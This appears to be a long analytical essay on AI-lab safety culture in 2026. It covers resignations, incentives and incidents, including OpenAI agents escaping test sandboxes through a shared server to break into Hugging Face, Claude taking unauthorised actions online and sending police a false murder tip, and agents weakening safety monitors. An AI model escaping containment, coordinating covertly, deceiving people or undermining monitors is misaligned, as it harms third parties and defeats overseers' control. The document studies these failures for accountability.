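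New offices make the problem worse because the experienced people are elsewhere. *Sora's Architect Exits OpenAI as Cerebras Files IPO on $10B Backlog*, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic leased enough space in London to grow from 200 people to roughly 800. If Anthropic fills the building, each current employee there will have about three newcomers to teach, unless the company sends more people from San Francisco.

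Three former Anthropic employees and two others who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people out of more than 5,000 can't establish how widespread the trouble was. A spokesperson answered that the company remains true to its vision of AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center", but didn't address whether growth had made this harder.

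### David Robinson's resignation

The most detailed criticism of a lab's culture in 2026 came from David Robinson, who had spent years writing OpenAI's safety documents and led transparency work on its safety team. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) (roughly, "A resignation letter from an OpenAI veteran reveals the truth Altman least wants to admit") reports that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches. On 3 October he explained why he had left in an essay in The Atlantic.

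Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay at length. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This is plausible given the headcounts. He must have joined in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had 770 employees that November, and even if all of them had stayed, they would have made up only about a sixth of the staff by March 2026.

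Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He called this trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. One of his examples was that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. 爱范儿 adds that he cited Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board and had written of a real risk that people will soon irreversibly lose control of AI. Robinson reasoned that if Christiano is right, the company has to get things nearly right the first time, because it may not get a chance to fix the mistake.

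Robinson agreed with people who had left earlier that AI companies are far too careless, but thought that arguing about particular rules or new laws didn't go deep enough. He blamed the culture of Silicon Valley, which he argued succeeds through extreme confidence and lacks the humility that dangerous technology requires. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

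In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running reactors without a meltdown, or keeping a growing financial system from collapsing. He can't have met everyone in a company of thousands, so such people may have worked there. But he was better placed than most to meet them, because his job was to find out what every team had done about safety before a launch. Without such colleagues to learn from, OpenAI's staff could only read about these safety habits.

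He also said he didn't stay and try to change things because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider large changes, let alone make them. The same shortage of time would affect teaching, and newcomers can pick up the habit of rushing from senior colleagues who are hurrying towards a launch.

Robinson is well placed to judge the limits of a written framework, since he knew this one as well as anybody. But he may also have a reason to blame the culture, because the alternative is to blame a document he helped write. Besides cultural change, he wanted "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company, so he evidently doubted that OpenAI's staff could change its habits by themselves.

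OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. He also promised tighter security for research and testing, training that teaches models to act responsibly as well as finish tasks, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which supports the claim that it holds models back. The rest of the reply lists technical and procedural measures and doesn't address Robinson's complaints about who works at OpenAI, how long they stay and whether they have time to think.

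### Other departures and protests

Many people had left before Robinson. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and said his team had struggled to get computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's other leader, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was one of them, told Fortune (2024) that their number had dropped from about 30 to 16. He thought people were giving up individually, without any plan.

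Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for more powerful AI, left the company in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He said neither OpenAI nor the world was ready, but he left largely because he wanted to publish more freely, and he was careful not to present his departure as a protest.

The departures of February 2026 had little in common except their timing. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that he had repeatedly seen, including in himself, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and said he might study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) recounts that she announced her departure in a New York Times essay comparing the company to Facebook. Intelligibberish's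 *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also broke up a seven-person team that month that worked on the company's mission, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist"; he left in July.

When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also decided to leave, Gizmodo compared safety leadership there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying. A team whose leader changes every year or so has to learn each new leader's preferences, and may stop trying to distinguish those preferences from principles, as the residents Bosk studied sometimes did with their surgeons' preferences.

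In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he spoke to more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI systems by themselves.

Some people protested without leaving. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Like Nitobe's samurai, the two employees could only try to persuade their superiors.

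Around 2 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Achiam, by then an outsider, objected that the public couldn't judge such a severe step without knowing what kind of information was involved. No evidence links the dismissals to Robinson's resignation a day later. Colleagues who didn't know what the three had done would have had to guess what the company punishes, and some probably became more cautious about what they wrote down.

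### A code that is breaking, or one worth leaving for?

Leike, Robinson and Coxon each held a standard firmly enough to give up an excellent job over it, and must have learned it somewhere, possibly from colleagues at the lab they criticised. These exits therefore don't prove that safety norms at the labs are collapsing.

Members of a declining organisation can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that those who care most about quality often leave first, though their complaints would have been the most useful. A strong code can therefore lead the people who hold it to leave the organisation.

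Both readings can be true. The norm was strong among the people who left but lacked influence over decisions at the top. Leike's word "backseat" and the executives' answer to the two employees support this. The cancelled launch is evidence against it, since the people who cancelled it had stayed.

The number of protest resignations is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people leave for other reasons. With 18% annual turnover, a company of 4,500 loses about 800 people a year. In 2026, a handful of people publicly gave safety concerns as their reason for leaving. Others may have left for the same reason but kept quiet because they wanted another job in the industry or didn't want to hurt their friends. An anonymous survey of what leavers had raised internally and what happened next would be much better evidence than another open letter.

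It would also help to know whether juniors on the teams these people left kept raising the same objections. If they did, the code outlasted the people who taught it, as the exaggerated estimates did in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment. If they stopped, the code probably depended on a few individuals. No lab has published anything that would settle this.

### What money does

Robinson's critics focused more on his money than on OpenAI's culture. 爱范儿 collected reactions from social media and from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. One person proposed that anyone who announces leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Another said such essays came from people who had made enough money in AI and could now say what they liked about it. A few suspected a publicity stunt for OpenAI's share offering. Robinson had acknowledged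 hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

The charge may well be right about timing, since an employee with a mortgage and unsold shares has much more to lose than one who has sold them. But that doesn't make the criticism false. One of Robinson's defenders argued on the forum that people without money don't dare to speak, and that having enough money to speak safely doesn't make someone a liar. A former employee who still owns shares is also arguing against their own interest, since the criticism might reduce the shares' value, which is another reason disclosure would be useful.

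Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms, OpenAI abandoned them, and he kept his shares. He couldn't have known this would happen when he refused, so his protest is much better evidence of conviction than one by somebody who had already sold their shares.

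Money probably matters more for those who stay. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An engineer who delays a launch may reduce their colleagues' wealth, and the colleagues know it. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so its employees can check the company's market value every day. Nolan writes that the market valued it at about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading, but closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month.

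OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much they can do when they act together. The board had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. His dismissal had also put in doubt a pending sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Loyalty, fear for the company and money all gave employees reasons to want him back, so nobody can say how much each contributed. No safety complaint at a lab has had comparable support from employees.

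An episode at Anthropic seems to go against Nitobe's view that money weakens a code, but it can't show what employees would have done if their conscience and their financial interests had conflicted. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs enormous sums to join it. Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match, because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues, and he later said that few had left. Those who stayed may have done so out of conviction, but staying also turned out to be very profitable. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and on its first day of trading it was worth nearly thirty times as much, though each share rose by less because Anthropic had issued many new ones.

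### Why AI is a hard field for a safety culture

Robinson wanted to borrow from industries that already know how to be careful. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), the policy researcher David Manheim also looked to such industries, but gave several reasons why borrowing from them is difficult: people in AI disagree about which risks matter most, they have no standard set of safety practices, and changing any organisation's culture is slow and difficult, even when everybody agrees on the aim.

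The people who left the labs disagreed about the risks. Hitzig worried about advertising, Coxon about machines that improve themselves, and Robinson about haste in general. Pilots all agree that a crash is a failure, so a junior pilot can learn what to avoid from any of them. A junior engineer at an AI lab might learn from one mentor that the real danger is a chatbot that encourages suicide, and from another that this is a distraction from preventing the end of the world. Even if both mentors are conscientious, the engineer could conclude that safety is a matter of personal preference.

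The lack of standard practices limits what an expert from another field could teach. Someone from a nuclear plant could bring valuable habits to any lab, such as planning slowly, questioning reassuring instrument readings and reporting near misses without embarrassment. But a reactor operator knows which readings should cause alarm, because engineers understand reactors well and have decades of records. At an AI lab, nobody is sure what the equivalent readings measure. Robinson himself wrote that the industry's "measures of how well" AI systems fit human values are coarse, and that models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

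Manheim recommended that developers look for risks systematically, employ people to attack their own systems, and put safety ahead of profit. The labs already do much of the first two. The third is harder to teach, because a newcomer will believe it only after seeing a senior colleague give up something valuable and keep everyone else's respect. The people who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at OpenAI gave their colleagues one such example, though executives had earlier set a different one by telling two worried employees that the tests couldn't wait.

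## Were the AI incidents of 2026 failures of rules or of habits?

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security turned out to be right. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. In its August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Robinson blamed Silicon Valley's culture. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

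Whether an incident was a failure of rules or of habits matters because the remedies differ. A company that had no rule for a situation can write one, but adding a rule will do little if staff ignored the one they already had.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| No rule covered the case | Documents from before the incident don't mention such a case, and staff disagree about who should have acted |
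| A rule existed, but staff didn't follow it | A document from before the incident, and a record of somebody departing from it |
| Staff lacked the habit of checking or reporting | Somebody had the information and the authority to act, but treated what they saw as normal |
| A technical barrier failed whatever people believed | Staff had no warning, or did everything a careful person would do, and the incident still happened |

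An incident may start for one reason and continue for another, so it helps to ask separately why it began and why nobody stopped it sooner.

One can easily use the test to blame habits for everything, because a sufficiently careful person could have made up for almost any missing rule. It is fairer to ask what colleagues or similar organisations did with the same information. The remedy a company chooses is also weak evidence of the cause, because companies can announce a new policy or firewall much more easily than greater suspicion among their on-call engineers.

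### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct route to the internet, but the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In May they began leaving notes for one another on that server, and later they used flaws in the server's software to get online. The table, based on OpenAI's report, shows what staff learned and did.

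| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents with forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to agents that were using the server as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After the server crashed, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
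| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm pointed to the hacking tests | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | They found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | They told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public the next day |

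The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended, and nearly eight weeks after a team first saw agents online where they shouldn't have been.

The break-in almost certainly began with a technical failure. The agents used flaws that the maker of the server's software didn't know about, and no policy or professional habit can repair an unknown flaw.

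It is harder to explain why nobody stopped the agents earlier. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 included a general procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But OpenAI writes in the technical report that agents' behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* describes employees' "Responsibility to Speak Up" and treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, but such a policy helps only employees who already think something is wrong.

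The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents were talking to each other through a server meant for software packages, and they let the test continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm during one can look like good news about the model. The agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but responders found this only eight days later, when the server crashed. Even then, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate the significance of the agents' message board. People below them had already dismissed it as a side effect of the test, much as NASA's engineers had come to accept eroded O-rings.

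The delay was therefore probably a failure of habit, made worse by a procedure that didn't specify when to involve senior people. This isn't certain, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff relied on what earlier tests had taught them or followed a written instruction to let such tests run, in which case the fault lay in the instruction.

A more ordinary check, of whether the test's tasks could be solved, might have removed much of the agents' motive. An agent that never gives up has a strong reason to look elsewhere for an answer it can't find honestly. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

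OpenAI's remedies were mostly new barriers and written procedures. It added separate layers of network isolation and extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to cover research tests. It is also writing a protocol that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may order a pause. The plan includes training for models but none for the staff who answer alarms.

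With its new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, OpenAI is trying to change a habit. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it, but under the new rule somebody needs a reason to let it continue. Boisjoly said the burden of proof shifted the other way before the Challenger launch. Even under the new rule, an engineer who regards network attacks as normal during a hacking test could still call the alarm false.

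OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a useful improvement if the people who get the alert act on it, but an alert they got in June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

### What the outside investigators could see

Nearly everything known about the staff's conduct comes from OpenAI, and the best independent evidence is about the agents. According to METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026, copy at beSpacific), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI chose as the scope of the incident, according to Greenblatt (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board during that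 period.

This week was a reasonable choice for studying how the agents behaved, but it starts too late for studying how people behaved. By 7 July, staff had already seen the message board, let a test continue, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at those days. A commenter on the copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, gets after a crash.

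According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has similarly proposed that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. Investigators would mainly ask about the models' "motives" and how training produced them. These are good questions, but investigators who asked only these could explain every message the agents wrote without learning why the person on call in June thought the test could continue.

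### The wiki, the monitor and the training mistake

The break-in wasn't the only time OpenAI's agents wrote to other people's websites. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

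OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Somebody must have told them, so the habit of reporting upwards seems to have worked, but the company then kept quiet. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is neither. This is the best example of an incident that no rule clearly covered, and OpenAI more or less agreed when it said it was "past time" to define standards.

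On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. The classification is moderately secure. The missing rule explains why OpenAI wasn't required to disclose, but Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed its own agents' break-ins in July, before any outsider exposed them.

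OpenAI later reported a failure of almost the opposite kind. A monitor alerted staff to what a model was doing but failed to stop the model, though OpenAI had designed it to do so. The fault in the monitor was fairly clearly technical, whatever anyone at the company believed about safety. Whether habits also failed depends on what staff did after the alert, since a person who gets a warning can stop a model by hand. An automatic stop that usually works may weaken the habit of checking, because people come to assume it has dealt with the problem.

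None of these cases clearly involves a rule that staff knew and ignored. The closest is described in a weak source, a community post called *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. According to the post, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several GPT-5 models during training. Its policy forbids this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. If it was an accident, the people involved may have respected the rule but had no check to detect that they were breaking it.

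### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found three in which Claude had reached the internet and compromised real systems. The test instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it.

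Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August while collecting records to share with METR. The incident dated from January, so the faulty connection had gone unnoticed for months.

The misconfigured network was a technical fault, but an engineer could have caught it by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment. Everyone seems to have trusted the statement that there was no internet. The case therefore fits a missing habit of checking better than a failed barrier. This classification is firmer than the one for OpenAI's delay because the check would have taken so little effort.

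The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar incident that involved no misunderstanding, because it had left internet access on deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes this as the institute's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Checking the connection would have changed nothing, since the problem was the practice of leaving it on. The institute no longer does this as standard.

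Anthropic was also slow to notice a much less dangerous incident. Staff had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its report two days later. Until Anthropic told them, the police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)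 reports that they then found it marked as spam and that no investigator had received it.

The tip itself is a fairly clear case of a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that staff had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Lying to a murder inquiry could count as destructive, in which case the model broke a rule it had. But any list of forbidden actions for randomly chosen web pages is bound to leave something out, and stopping the test from sending anything to a real site would have been a surer precaution.

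The 72 days are harder to classify. The tip was in Anthropic's logs all along, which suggests that nobody was in the habit of checking what this test did. But the company keeps far more records than people can read. After finding the January incident, it used software to search about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this had turned up nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. The Haiku run may have been among those transcripts and been passed over because a false tip isn't a break-in, or it may not have been included, in which case nobody had checked it yet.

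At that scale, a program has to carry out the habit of checking, and somebody has to think to tell it what to look for. The delay in finding the tip was as much a failure of monitoring as of conduct, and we can't confidently choose between the two. The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police were a matter of conduct alone. Anthropic may have spent them investigating, but it could have called the police on the first day and still investigated. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

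Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or bypassed a fee for data. The company judged their impact minimal, but briefed the White House because some of the sites involved belonged to government agencies. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and began changing how it trains Claude.

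Anthropic had made other changes after the break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams reassigned to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. The reassignment comes closest to training people, since engineers who spend weeks repairing test environments may look at the next one differently.

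### Were these just engineering faults?

According to dpa (2026), Anthropic first said its July cases were closer to a failure of testing infrastructure and operating procedures than of the models' values. A sceptic could go further and say that all these incidents were engineering problems, which neither a culture nor a document would have prevented.

The rebuilt server at OpenAI is the best evidence for this view. On 5 and 6 July, responders took most of the steps a manual would list. They removed the shared password the agents had abused, blocked the known flaws and informed the software's maker. But the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in later tests.

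But people decided to restart those tests two days after finding that an intruder had controlled the server, and before the leaders in charge understood how the agents had been cooperating. A more cautious team could have kept the tests off until then. Executives had already told two worried employees that testing had to go ahead quickly, which probably made a long pause harder to propose. Anthropic's phrase "operating procedures" also covers what people do and what they fail to check. The engineering explanation accounts well for how OpenAI's agents got out, but it doesn't explain well why they had as long as they did.

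The warnings of May, June and early July also support the claim in California's suit that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape, though an attack on another company was harder to predict. A court wouldn't have to decide whether habits or rules were to blame, because "inadequate safeguards" could include both. The suit may still uncover the internal messages that would settle that question, including whatever the on-call staff wrote on 27 June.

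### What disclosure proves

Both companies published embarrassing details of their own incidents, which suggests that some norm of openness was working. OpenAI disclosed its incident the day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed cases that nobody outside the company had noticed.

OpenAI's openness in July is weaker evidence than its handling of the wiki. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so the truth would probably have come out soon. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki before outsiders did, but waited to disclose it until researchers found it.

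The false tip is a better test of openness, because it lay in a spam folder and the police had no reason to look for it. Anthropic could almost certainly have said nothing, but it told the police and then the public. This is good evidence of a habit of reporting, at least among the people who handled the case. But that habit could not help until someone noticed the tip, and nobody at Anthropic did for ten weeks.

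## Can AI agents learn an unwritten code?

Samurai, surgeons and sailors learned their norms over years from the people around them. AI agents now do much of the work at the leading AI labs, but they have no childhood, no career and no senior colleagues to watch. If the labs' safety depends partly on norms that staff teach one another, it matters whether agents can learn those norms too, and what happens to the people who used to do the agents' work.

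### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Research is harder to count, but *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that Claude led less than 1% of that work in February and 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings.

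OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports how often agents finish the work researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without any human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement could come from researchers learning what agents are good at and handing over different tasks.

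The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each researcher also worked eight hours, agents accounted for about 85% of the total hours. These hours show how often an agent rather than a person is making the small choices, though they don't measure useful work.

Some of those choices affect safety directly. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, compared with 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Somebody watching a training run has to judge which oddities are worth reporting. EconoTimes also mentions an OpenAI incident report from October about two of the company's coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

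### Reading a rule or being trained

A developer can give an agent a norm by starting a task with a text, such as a list of forbidden actions or a description of how a team works. The text affects only the tasks in which the agent reads it. The developer can also train the agent's model by showing it many situations, rewarding or ranking its answers, and adjusting its internal numbers so that answers like the better ones become more likely. The model then tends to act that way without any text to read.

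Anyone can check written rules, and a developer can correct them in a minute, but they will have gaps. The instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't mention forms, so whether it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip depended on what it had learned in training. Ryle's cook needed some training before a recipe was any use, and an agent likewise needs some before it can use written rules.

Training covers cases that nobody thought to write down, but the developer can't read what the model has learned. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil gives the right answer for every number up to 1000 but has learned a different rule from the one he was taught. Similarly, a model that behaves well in every training exercise may have learned to be honest, or to be honest only when somebody seems to be checking. Further tests can make one explanation more likely than the other, though the model may recognise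 those tests too.

Anthropic uses a written document to train Claude. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. The description wasn't in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic data (training examples that a model writes) and to rank Claude's responses.

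Claude had therefore learned the text well enough to recite much of it, as Japanese conscripts learned their rescript. Being able to recite a rule is poor evidence that someone will follow it, as the rebel officers of 1936 showed. But Claude's recitation does show that a trained model may be able to state a rule as well as follow it by habit.

### The constitution and Nitobe's education of character

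Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is 84 pages long, and its primary audience is Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The constitution distinguishes between getting a model to follow clear rules and cultivating good values and judgement in it. Anthropic mostly chose the second and explains its reasons at length. It kept a few firm rules for cases where a mistake would be disastrous, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

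SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply Anthropic's earlier, plainer guidelines to new situations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that good judgement requires models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it unintended lessons. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. The Ontario nurses who ticked boxes early had learned much the same thing from having to fill in a form.

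This is close to Nitobe's view that training should build character first. The constitution also gives the kind of clear explanation Nitobe wished somebody had given of honour.

But the methods are nearly opposite. Samurai training neglected reasoning, which a reader needs to follow 84 pages of argument. A samurai boy got plenty of practice and few reasons, from a teacher whose self-control he could see. Claude learns partly from examples that a model wrote, and the model sacrificed nothing to write them.

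Correction also works differently for AI agents. A samurai who disgraced himself kept living among people who remembered it. An agent usually starts a new task with no memory of the last one, so a rebuke affects later tasks only if somebody adds it to the agent's instructions or training.

Agents do have one advantage over human recruits, because copying a model copies its norms. A lab that goes from a thousand agents to ten thousand doesn't have to teach nine thousand newcomers, so growth alone doesn't dilute those norms. But every copy also has the same faults, and none was trained differently in a way that might lead it to object. The norms are at risk when the developer replaces the model, because the whole workforce changes at once. OpenAI found through testing that GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch it cancelled, lacked some of its predecessor's better habits.

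### Nine agents and a hospital budget

Even good training may not be enough once agents work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team of Claude agents would make the same choices as one agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal, but the budget was only enough to treat 14.

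Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a project manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

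The pattern reversed in a second task, where agents built a news recommender from a collection in which the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program and noticed the harm less often than single agents did, and when they noticed it, they were less likely to try to fix it. The coders tended to keep to their own part of the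 job, which is often what a user wants from an agent.

The researchers also tried several changes to the team. The table shows each change's average gain over the ordinary team across models, in percentage points, and how much of that gain remained after adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. If little remains, those three behaviours account for most of the gain.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remains |
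|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
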